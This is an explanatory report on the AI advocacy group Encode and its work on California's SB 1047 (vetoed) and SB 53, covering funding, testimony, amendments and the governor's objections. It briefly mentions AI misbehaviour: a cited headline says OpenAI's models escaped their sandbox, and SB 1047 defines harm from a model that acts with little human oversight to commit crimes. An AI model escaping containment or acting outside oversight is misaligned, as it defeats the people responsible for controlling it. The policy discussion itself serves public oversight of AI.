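# Encode's campaigns for state AI safety laws, from SB 1047 and its veto to SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315

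## Who Encode is and how an outside group helps write a state law

Encode is a US advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence (AI). Sneha Revanur founded it in California in July 2020, when she was 15, and it was called Encode Justice until about 2025. The group is best known for its work on state laws about the most powerful AI systems. It helped write SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. It then helped write a successor, SB 53, which became law a year later. It also backed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, both of which are now law.

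Four terms recur in these campaigns. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models, which the bills define mainly by how much computation was used to train it. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with making a biological weapon. A third-party audit is a check by an independent body on whether the developer follows that plan and the law. Federal preemption is an act of Congress that overrides state laws or bars states from making them.

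### From bail algorithms to catastrophic risk

Encode began as a campaign against a single ballot measure. In 2020 California voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Critics thought the system was racially biased, according to BusinessLIVE's *US youth activists fight for ‘algorithmic justice’* (2021). Revanur, then a high school student in San Jose, organised other students against the measure, which lost by 13 points in November. Encode Justice claimed part of the credit, along with other California advocacy groups. Its contribution is hard to measure, since the students' group was four months old.

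The students stayed together and moved on to surveillance, disinformation and facial recognition. Members volunteered at weekend phone banks to press officials on particular policies, and by 2021 they had met more than 20 elected officials, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'An uprising'*. The watchdog site InfluenceWatch reported over 600 student members for October 2023. By June 2024, the digital rights group EFF (2024) put the number at over 1,000, in chapters across more than 40 states and 30 countries.

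The group began working on catastrophic risk later. Revanur explained the change in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. The interview was recorded on 26 and 28 May 2026, according to Encode's *80,000 Hours Podcast* (2026) page. In 2020 she expected society to hand more and more decisions to AI, with criminal justice as her main example. She thought the main danger was that the AI would not be good enough, and that people would overrate it and defer to biased or unreliable systems. She told 80,000 Hours that she had been "fundamentally a capabilities sceptic", and friends who worried about much more capable AI could not persuade her otherwise. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out in her first year at college and she used such systems every day. She now worries that society underrates what AI will be able to do and is not preparing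 for it.

Encode's name changed gradually. In its press releases on events of late 2024, Encode used both the short name and the long one, and its description of itself was also changing. In some releases it still called itself the world's "first and largest youth movement" for safe and responsible AI, with 1,300 young people behind it. In another, on a new law about AI in nuclear weapons systems, it called itself "a leading voice in responsible AI development and national security" and didn't mention youth.

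### Staff and money

In late August 2026, Encode's website listed ten staff, seven in Washington and one, the director of California policy, in Sacramento. Revanur is president, and Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen recently became co-executive directors. In 2024 Gandhi was Vice President of Political Affairs and in that role led Encode's work on SB 1047, according to Tech Policy Press' *Sunny Gandhi* page.

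Encode's staff learned a good part of what they know about SB 1047 and SB 53 while working for other employers. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund when 80,000 Hours interviewed him about SB 1047 in August 2024. The fund, the advocacy affiliate of a research nonprofit, was backing the bill, like Encode. By July 2025 Calvin was testifying on SB 53 for Encode, according to CalMatters' *Nathan Calvin* page. Seve Christian, Encode's director of California policy, previously worked in the legislature for seven years and was the lead legislative staffer for SB 53, according to Encode's *Seve Christian* page.

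According to InfluenceWatch, Encode's early money came mainly from Omidyar Network, a philanthropy of eBay's founder. Encode now names seven foundations and funds among its supporters, along with individual donors, and it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies. Two of the seven have published amounts. Future of Life Institute's grant page *Encode* (2025) lists a recommendation of $250,000 for general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $516,000 for Encode from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. These are modest sums for a group that works in several state capitals and in Congress. Encode also spends modestly on federal lobbying, with $50,000 in expenses in a report that Gandhi filed with the U.S. Senate (2025) in July 2025.

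The rule on corporate money means that the companies the bills would regulate do not pay for Encode's work on them, but the rule does not make Encode's funders neutral. Tallinn's 2025 round also included $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode's partner on SB 1047, so some groups that support the same bill share a donor.

### How a California bill becomes law

A bill needs a legislator to carry it. This lead legislator, called the bill's author in California, introduces it in his or her own house. The letters SB mean that a bill started in the Senate. State Senator Scott Wiener carried both SB 1047 and SB 53. An outside group may bring a bare idea or a complete draft, but the Office of Legislative Counsel, the legislature's legal staff, produces the text that members consider, according to California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills*.

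The bill then goes to committees, which examine first its policy and then its cost. Members can pass it, pass it with amendments, vote it down, or put it in the "suspense file" for a later hearing. Before a hearing, according to the California Energy Commission, staff prepare an analysis that explains the bill and typically lists the organisations for and against it. Most bills that die do so in committee. *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,914 Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 in sectors that climate change affects. Committees stopped 41% of them, while only 2% lost a floor vote.

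A bill that gets through committee goes to a vote of the whole house, and then the other house repeats the process. According to the California Budget & Policy Center, the second house typically amends the bill again, and the first house must then hold a "concurrence" vote on the changes. If it rejects them, three senators and three Assembly members meet to agree on a common text. After that, the governor can sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. He generally has 12 days to decide, or 30 at the end of a session, when hundreds of bills reach him within a few weeks, according to the California Globe. The legislature has 60 days to override a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in each house, according to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*.

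### Where a co-sponsor comes in

In California, an outside organisation can take part in nearly all of these steps as a co-sponsor, which means it formally backs a bill and helps to draft and negotiate it. (In New York and Illinois, a "sponsor" is the elected member who carries the bill.) The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

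A co-sponsor's work starts before the bill is public, with the idea, the draft and the talking points. Co-sponsors often lead the testimony at hearings. Revanur testified on SB 1047 on 2 April and 18 June 2024, according to CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* page. Between hearings, co-sponsors gather letters of support, and the committee's analysis lists the writers' names so members can see who wants the bill. Co-sponsors also help negotiate amendments and defend the outcome. After Wiener amended SB 1047 in August 2024, Calvin, a co-sponsor's lawyer, explained the changes to the public in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, presenting them as answers to the concerns of industry, academics and open-source developers.

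Outside groups have been called bill "sponsors" since at least the 1920s, according to KQED's 2015 investigation, *For California's Powerful, Following the Law Often Means Writing It Yourself*. *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), which draws on bill analyses from 1993 to 2014, found that 40% of the bills introduced had an outside sponsor on record, compared with more than 60% of the bills that became law. Sponsored bills were still more likely to become law after the analysis matched bills on a number of other characteristics. This does not prove that sponsors help bills pass, because groups have good reason to put their effort into bills that can win. The counts also depend on what legislators choose to disclose. KQED found a sponsor on record for only 15% of bills in 2013-14, down from 39% in 2007-08. One legislator's chief of staff said the share fell because offices were embarrassed by critical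 newspaper coverage in 2010 and stopped identifying so many sponsors.

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that co-sponsorship put Encode "in the room" for many of the negotiations on SB 1047 and SB 53, and that groups in other states do not usually get such a close role. Custom and term limits may help explain California's openness. By custom, the outside group has a recognised place beside the lead legislator, so it does not have to ask for each meeting as a favour. Term limits have also left members with less policy experience, as KQED noted, and an office without its own expert will accept help from an outside one. This fits the pattern in *Groups as Lawmakers*, which is that legislators carry fewer group bills as they gain experience. Few offices in 2024 probably had much experience with frontier models.

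The lead legislator still decides, and Revanur herself described many of the choices on both bills as Wiener's. A co-sponsor's contribution is also unusually hard for outsiders to check, because at the time of KQED's investigation neither house required members to disclose a sponsor's work, even if the sponsor had written the whole bill. Letters for and against a bill are public documents, but even Capitol insiders struggle to obtain them. CalMatters (2026) had been seeking better access for more than a year when two Assembly members introduced legislation in February 2026 to put the letters online. Readers can therefore confirm from public records that Encode co-sponsored a bill and testified for it, but there is often little evidence beyond the negotiators' word that Encode won or saved a particular clause.

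### Volunteers or a small staff

An outside group that wants to help write a state law can organise volunteers to call their representatives and fill a hearing room. Or it can hire a small staff who know the bill text and convene other organisations that have their own stake in it. Encode started with volunteers and now relies almost entirely on a small paid staff.

Revanur gave 80,000 Hours two reasons. The first was that she concluded the volunteer network produced too little to justify the great effort of building it. Encode could get many students to call a member of Congress or turn out in a particular state, but it was hard to get political results from that with unpaid people of high school and college age. The second was that she did not think she could honestly present herself as the voice of the public, because people's views on AI are diverse and often half-formed. She would rather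 bring in groups that already know what they want, such as child-safety organisations and mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and let them speak for themselves.

Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggested that the timing was odd, because the public has become angry about AI and a grassroots movement might be better placed to use that anger than a team of policy specialists. Revanur's answer about cost is plausible, but she offered no figures for it, and Encode Justice claimed that in its volunteer years it contributed to local limits on surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle. Phone banking is less useful for a bill on frontier models, though, which goes through months of argument over definitions and thresholds.

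Independent research offers some support for Encode's method. Cohen and colleagues built an index measuring the variety of organisations that wrote letters supporting each climate bill. Bills with more varied supporters were more likely to get out of committee, even after the researchers accounted for lobbying. They also cite work by Lorenz on more than 4,700 bills in Congress, which found that a coalition's diversity mattered more in committee than its size or money. Two things limit how far this applies to AI. The effect in California was strongest where well-established organisations lobbied little or not at all, which is not the case in a fight with the technology industry. The California study also stops at the committee vote, while Encode's first big bill passed every committee and both houses before the governor vetoed it.

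Encode has a weaker claim to represent anyone now that it is a small staff. "Youth-led" still accurately described who ran the group in late 2024, and in February 2025 the Future of Life Institute's grant page still described Encode as young people mobilising policymakers and the public. By August 2026 the group was calling itself "a small advocacy team". Ten professionals can have a young founder without having the support of many young people, but a legislator who hears "youth-led" may well imagine the thousand students of 2024.

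### Does a broad coalition water down its demands?

The groups Encode relies on want different things, which is less of a problem with a volunteer network. They include religious and family conservatives, bereaved parents, actors and musicians. Qureshi raised the standard objection that such a wide coalition can only ask for what everybody accepts, which may dilute the goal Encode cares about most.

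Revanur called this a fair concern. She said it matters less when the coalition is trying to block something, as in the fight against federal preemption, because people with different aims can oppose the same thing more easily than they can agree on a programme. In other cases she relies on internal limits and trust. Encode decides in advance what it will not support and tells its partners. When a partner asks it to back a child-safety bill, for instance, Calvin checks the text for conflicts with free speech. Trust takes longer to build. Partners who have been through several campaigns with Encode will call about a line they dislike, listen to the explanation and often accept it, while a group that didn't know Encode would have kept objecting.

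This answers half of the objection. Internal limits can keep Encode from signing a bad bill, but they cannot make its partners want a strong one, which was Qureshi's point. A letter to the leaders of the US Senate of 16 September 2026, published by Encode's frequent ally Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), is better evidence on that point. Encode signed it alongside Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent audits, and the right of states to go further than Congress. These demands go well beyond the lowest common denominator, and beyond SB 53, which does not require third-party audits. However, signing the letter was easy because none of these groups had to give up anything of its own to include those demands, as they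 might if a senator offered child-safety rules in exchange for dropping the audits.

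## SB 1047: the first bill, the veto and Encode's response

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Encode Justice co-sponsored it with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, which contributed the idea of a public computing cluster. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* lists ten amended versions of the bill between March and August.

### What the final bill required

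The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if that computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, if that computing cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have risen only with inflation.

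The bill's duties were all aimed at preventing "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, and other harms of similar severity. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere didn't count.

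Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. The protocol had to set out the tests the developer would run and the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, or using it inside the company for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

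Under the bill, developers could not have stopped employees from taking safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punished them for it. They would also have had to give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The public cluster, CalCompute, would have given researchers and start-ups cheap computing power, but the bill would only have started the planning, and only if a later budget funded it.

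The Attorney General would have enforced the developers' duties in court. If a violation caused death, injury, damage to property or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. The standard was "reasonable care", as in ordinary negligence law, so a developer who had been careful would not have been liable just because harm occurred.

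### The campaign and the amendments

The March version of the bill was harsher. It asked developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, that they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability" in a model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Developers who could not would have had to adopt extra safeguards. A new Frontier Model Division would have reviewed the certificates, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a model's deletion. By the end of August, Wiener had dropped the perjury clause, the division, the explicit power to have models deleted, and a rule that cloud companies publish their prices. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would approve the state's regulations and guidance, replaced the division.

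Encode's testimony is the best-documented part of its work on the bill. On 2 April Revanur, then 19, had two minutes before the Senate's judiciary committee. She spoke mainly for her generation, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). She said that society had failed to rein in social media, that her peers had suffered for it, and that the responsibility fell on California because Congress was stalled. Her testimony to an Assembly committee on 18 June, in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), focused more on the law. She said the bill would clarify developers' "duty of care" by building on existing tort law, under which people sue for injuries. She also pointed out that the companies had already made similar commitments voluntarily, and said it was time to codify them. Gandhi testified on 23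 April and 2 July, according to CalMatters.

In August Gandhi also wrote an op-ed, *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point that AI regulation will hurt innovation* (2024), and an open letter to members of Congress who opposed the bill. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that behind the scenes Encode did "a lot of work wrangling labour unions and Hollywood actors" and coordinated letters of support. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, partly confirmed this, writing that Encode recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA late in the campaign. He wrote that these actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it altogether, and that they backed the bill because they disliked AI.

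The lists of supporters are consistent with Encode's account. The committee listed 41 supporting organisations at the April hearing. Most were AI safety groups and start-ups, and the only union body represented iron workers. By June a representative of the service workers' union SEIU was speaking for the bill, and SAG-AFTRA later wrote to the governor. None of this shows which co-sponsor brought in which union.

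### Votes, supporters and opponents

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Astral Codex Ten gives the August votes as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. The majorities were comfortable, but the votes against the bill in the Senate rose from one to nine even as the bill became milder.

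Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported the bill, as Fortune (2024) reported. So did Elon Musk and his company xAI. Anthropic came to support it after Wiener adopted some of its suggestions, according to Astral Codex Ten, while OpenAI, Google and Meta were opposed. Other opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, several technology trade associations, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a group of California Democrats in Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Supporters and opponents had each published polls that favoured their own side. When the two sides agreed on a neutral wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

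Some opponents were wrong about what the bill said. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but Brookings pointed out that perjury requires a wilful lie. At the June hearing, a witness from a San Diego weather-forecasting company feared liability if an arsonist used its forecasts to pick a dry day, but conceded that the bill would not cover its model.

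Other objections were better. Jess Meyers of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, told the April hearing that the bill should have regulated harmful uses of models rather than their makers. She also said developers would have to anticipate dangers before they knew what a model could do. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce argued in June that liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from building large models. House Science Committee Democrats warned the Assembly's speaker that developers would stop sharing their models openly and that open research would move elsewhere.

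Supporters had decent answers on cost and on open models. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities and took no position on the bill, told the June hearing that such tests took weeks and cost at most a few million dollars. That is a small percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. The final bill's shutdown requirement covered only models the developer still controlled, and anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model became responsible for the result. The bill still posed a risk to open models because developers had to take reasonable care over cheaper modifications by strangers, which they cannot supervise once a model is public.

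Lofgren objected that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to as the senior Democrat on the House committee with jurisdiction over AI. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, told her and her colleagues that Congress could override California at any time, and that if they disliked state action they should write a federal law on the same risks. Wiener had made a similar point in April, saying that lobbyists told him in 2018 to leave net neutrality to Congress, which six years later still had not acted.

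This is a good reply to the argument about jurisdiction, but a weaker one to Dave Min, a state senator who voted for the bill in April but doubted that California could enforce it. Min compared AI to banking, where federal regulators pay more and attract better staff. A state without that expertise might create rules that companies could meet as a formality and then cite against stronger rules elsewhere. He urged Wiener to work out what the state could do well and limit the bill to that.

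### The veto, reason by reason

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California had a role in regulating AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to the bill's design.

Newsom first objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computing used to train them, although smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. This exasperated supporters. Astral Codex Ten replied that nobody in the debate had wanted to regulate small models: opponents had demanded guarantees that the bill would leave them alone, and supporters had gladly given them. That is a fair account of the politics, but it doesn't refute Newsom. The yearly updates would not have met his objection either, because the agency could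 change the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum cost, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have stayed outside the law. The March version had come closer to meeting it, because it also covered any model that could be expected to match the largest ones on common benchmarks, however little computing went into it. By August that clause was gone, and the bill had a fixed cost threshold to reassure small companies.

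Newsom also complained that the bill ignored where a system is used, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. Daylami had made a similar complaint in June, saying that a shutdown could reach harmless uses of a model. Astral Codex Ten answered that regulating uses makes no sense for the harms in the bill, since a terrorist who adapts a model to make a weapon will not comply with California's rules on weapons. The state can therefore usefully regulate only the developer. This answer seems right for this class of harm, and Newsom's examples, such as sensitive data, belong to a different kind of AI law.

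Newsom also feared that a law covering only large models would give the public "a false sense of security". Wiener replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from any American policymaker. Calvin, speaking for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". Newsom's concern would apply to almost any partial law, yet he had just signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills.

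Finally, Newsom wrote that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading researchers had helped to write it. Gandhi had made a better argument in his August letter, that society should not wait for perfect information before reducing a risk. He cited early signs of danger, including a study in which researchers turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary hacking skills. Still, the sponsors had told legislators that existing models did not pose the risks in question but that the next generation might. The bill therefore relied on a forecast, and Newsom could reasonably ask for a better one, though the tests it required would have produced some of the evidence he wanted.

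Wiener complained that the veto message as a whole faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also wrote that he would have welcomed this input "during the legislative process when there was time to make changes". The threshold had been public since the spring, so if Wiener's account is right, the governor's office did not raise a basic objection until it was too late to change the bill.

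### Encode's statement on the veto

Wiener's press release also carried statements from the three co-sponsors, and Gandhi's was the mildest. He called the veto "disappointing" and said that "we will not be stopped by it". He acknowledged that AI is "an exciting technology that will define the future" but admitted no fault in the bill. He warned that without such safeguards, AI might soon be used to disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or create biological weapons, and that the public would trust it even less. He promised that Encode would keep pushing for rules that protect the public "while fostering innovation", saying that people deserve both, but he did not promise another bill.

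Gandhi also blamed nobody, and didn't mention Newsom or the technology industry. Calvin named the governor and promised to go on "advocating fiercely". Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action went furthest, blaming the defeat on the "deep pocketed tech industry" and its interest in "exponential profit margins". According to Astral Codex Ten, some other supporters warned the industry that the next bill would come from people who liked the industry much less. Gandhi had been sharper in August, when he accused Pelosi and her colleagues of echoing industry talking points. He may not have held back on purpose after the veto, but his statement avoided offending Newsom, whose signature Encode would need for any second attempt.

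### What Encode later thought had gone wrong

By May 2026 Revanur thought the word "liability" had been politically toxic and had stirred up opposition to SB 1047. She told 80,000 Hours that the bill "wasn't even really proposing strict liability", which would make developers liable for harm even when they had taken proper care. She also thought advocates could make things worse by being too aggressive too soon, and that there was "some story" on which SB 1047 had done that. She now prefers to start with something a few companies already do voluntarily and turn it into law for all of them.

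The hearings support her account of what drove the opposition. In June Wiener said that the fundamental objection "really boils down to the liability piece". He had refused to include strict liability, a licence requirement or a right for private citizens to sue, and he complained that critics argued as if the bill included strict liability. It is less clear that the reaction was disproportionate. Wiener told the committee that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, and only if the developer had skipped its safety evaluation. But the final text also allowed penalties for an imminent threat to public safety or for a violation that injured one person. A good safety protocol counted in the developer's favour but did not guarantee that it would avoid liability. Wiener also confirmed, when a member asked, that the bill left existing tort law in place, so liability under the bill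 was an additional risk for companies. Encode had raised the subject too, since Revanur's June testimony presented the duty of care as one of the bill's merits.

Liability explains the veto less well. Newsom never mentions it in his veto message, and he wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The lesson holds only if the companies' fear of liability influenced him in some other way. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous supporters of the bill, suspected that donors had influenced him, and named the investor Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. That is possible, and a veto message may leave out the real motive, but the blog offers no direct evidence that Conway changed the outcome.

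The evidence that SB 1047 asked for too much is mixed. Most legislators were evidently not frightened off. Newsom's complaint about strict standards for basic functions fits Revanur's lesson, but his complaint about small models implies a wider law. Min's advice in April to pare the bill down supports her better, because he voted for the bill and gave the advice before the fight grew bitter. After the veto, Ball similarly suggested splitting the bill and pursuing audits, whistleblower protection or transparency separately. Any setback to the cause was short, since SB 53 became law a year later.

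Encode was also already arguing for her preferred method of 2026, writing voluntary commitments into law, in June 2024. SB 1047 combined those commitments with outside audits, penalties tied to the cost of training and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. The companies had not volunteered for all of these.

### Winning the legislature and losing the governor

For an advocate, the more useful lesson may be that amendments that get a bill through the legislature can still give the governor grounds to object. From March to August, Wiener and the co-sponsors changed the bill to satisfy committees, companies and open-source developers. The changes kept the bill passing, but they did not have to satisfy the governor at each stage. The cost threshold, for example, answered the fear raised most often in the legislature, then became the first thing Newsom objected to. Before trading away a clause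 like the benchmark test, a co-sponsor should try to learn what the governor's staff think of its replacement. The staff may refuse to say, as Wiener's complaint suggests, but their silence late in the session is a warning.

Pelosi's colleagues wrote to Newsom in August to recommend a veto, before the Assembly had voted on the bill. A veto could stop the bill even if it passed the legislature, so opponents needed to persuade only him. He also had to consider the state's AI industry, which by his count included 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The other AI bills on his desk made a veto politically easier, since he could sign those and still say that he was regulating AI.

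Overriding Newsom's veto would have required a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, so the veto would have stood even if every supporter had been willing to defy a governor of their own party.

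## SB 53: rewriting the bill after the veto

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise the state on regulating these models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

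Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), before the working group had published anything. Encode co-sponsored it with Economic Security California Action and a new partner, the Secure AI Project.

### A small bill that grew in July

At first SB 53 contained only two of the less controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and the CalCompute plan. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed that version in April and received no timely letters of opposition. The whistleblower rules applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million on computing for a model. The bill did not yet require anyone to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

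The working group released a draft report on 18 March. Encode (2025) applauded it the same day and pointed out that its recommendations included important parts of SB 1047. Adam Billen, then Encode's vice president of public policy, singled out third-party audits, which he said could start a "race to the top" if combined with transparency. The final report, released on 17 June, endorsed no bill but recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check those disclosures. According to Transformer, the final report had no serious discussion of legal liability.

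The Senate passed a narrow version of SB 53 in May by 37 votes to 0. Later committee analyses print that result on their first page, but it does not show unanimous support for the eventual law. Senator Scott Wiener announced the transparency duties only on 9 July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the Attorney General about serious incidents within 15 days.

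A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed further amendments, including yearly third-party audits from 2030. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the audit requirement was "very central to the bill originally". That is true of SB 1047, but SB 53 contained the requirement for only about seven weeks.

### Codifying what companies already do

SB 53 used the drafting method that Revanur now prefers. In July, Encode AI (2025) presented the bill as codifying voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several companies already published safety frameworks and reports on their models. SB 53 made publication mandatory and added a penalty for large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks.

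The method makes a bill harder to oppose, because companies can't easily call their own existing practices unworkable. It also gives careful companies a reason to support the bill. Anthropic backed SB 53 in September, arguing that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

The drawback is that the companies decide what the duty requires. Under SB 53 a large developer must describe how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for how well it must do this. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger levels, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped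 Past California's AI Law*.

Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the "real win" was to build up regulators in well-resourced states, which could then act quickly if the federal government did not. She considers the safety plans a smaller achievement, since many companies were already producing them.

### What the September amendments removed

On 5 September, shortly before the final votes, Wiener narrowed the bill to meet opponents' objections. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. The second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), for a hearing on 11 September, lists what had changed. The main losses were these:

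| | After the July amendments | After the September amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Yearly revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | Reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
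| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death, injury or damage to property | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments for internal deployment | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |

Harm on a catastrophic scale still had to be reported in every case. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which now had to be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, down from 100.

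The penalties show how much milder SB 53 was than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used for the training run. SB 53 caps it at $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have been about $10 million for a run that cost just over $100 million, and $100 million for a run that cost $1 billion.

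However, SB 53's penalty is easier to incur. SB 1047's percentages applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined just for failing to publish a required document, and the cap applies to each violation separately. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

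The whistleblower clause lost its protection for some employees as well as for contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who notices a danger but doesn't work on safety must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. The working group had warned that a company can do something dangerous without breaking any law.

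The final bill also casts doubt on one of Newsom's stated reasons for the 2024 veto, that SB 1047 covered only the largest models. He signed SB 53 even though it kept the computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with high revenue, although the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. But SB 53 dropped the liability for catastrophes, as Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* stressed while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. This supports Revanur's belief that liability was the real problem with SB 1047, though SB 53 also dropped the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

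Newsom was also involved earlier this time. In 2024 Wiener had complained that the governor's objections came too late. With SB 53, Wiener told KQED, "we worked very hard with the governor" to produce a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

### Did Encode keep internal deployment in the law?

Revanur's most specific claim about Encode's influence on SB 53 concerns internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. She told 80,000 Hours that industry wanted the provisions on this removed and that they survived "primarily" because Encode negotiated hard. Internal deployment matters because a company's most capable model may be unreleased.

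The committee's analyses show that the clause stayed in the bill in a weaker form. The July version would have required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The September amendments required them only to send summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), every three months or on another reasonable schedule they chose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot read the results, but the published safety framework must still explain how the company manages such risks.

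Even after the assessments became confidential, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the clause and called quarterly reporting unnecessary. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain the summaries. The public record doesn't show who saved the clause. The working group may have helped, since it called oversight of internal testing "critical" in its report and the committee quoted that passage to explain the requirement. Encode may well have defended the clause in private, but Revanur's word is the only evidence that it was "primarily" responsible for saving it.

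### Did SB 1047 prepare the way?

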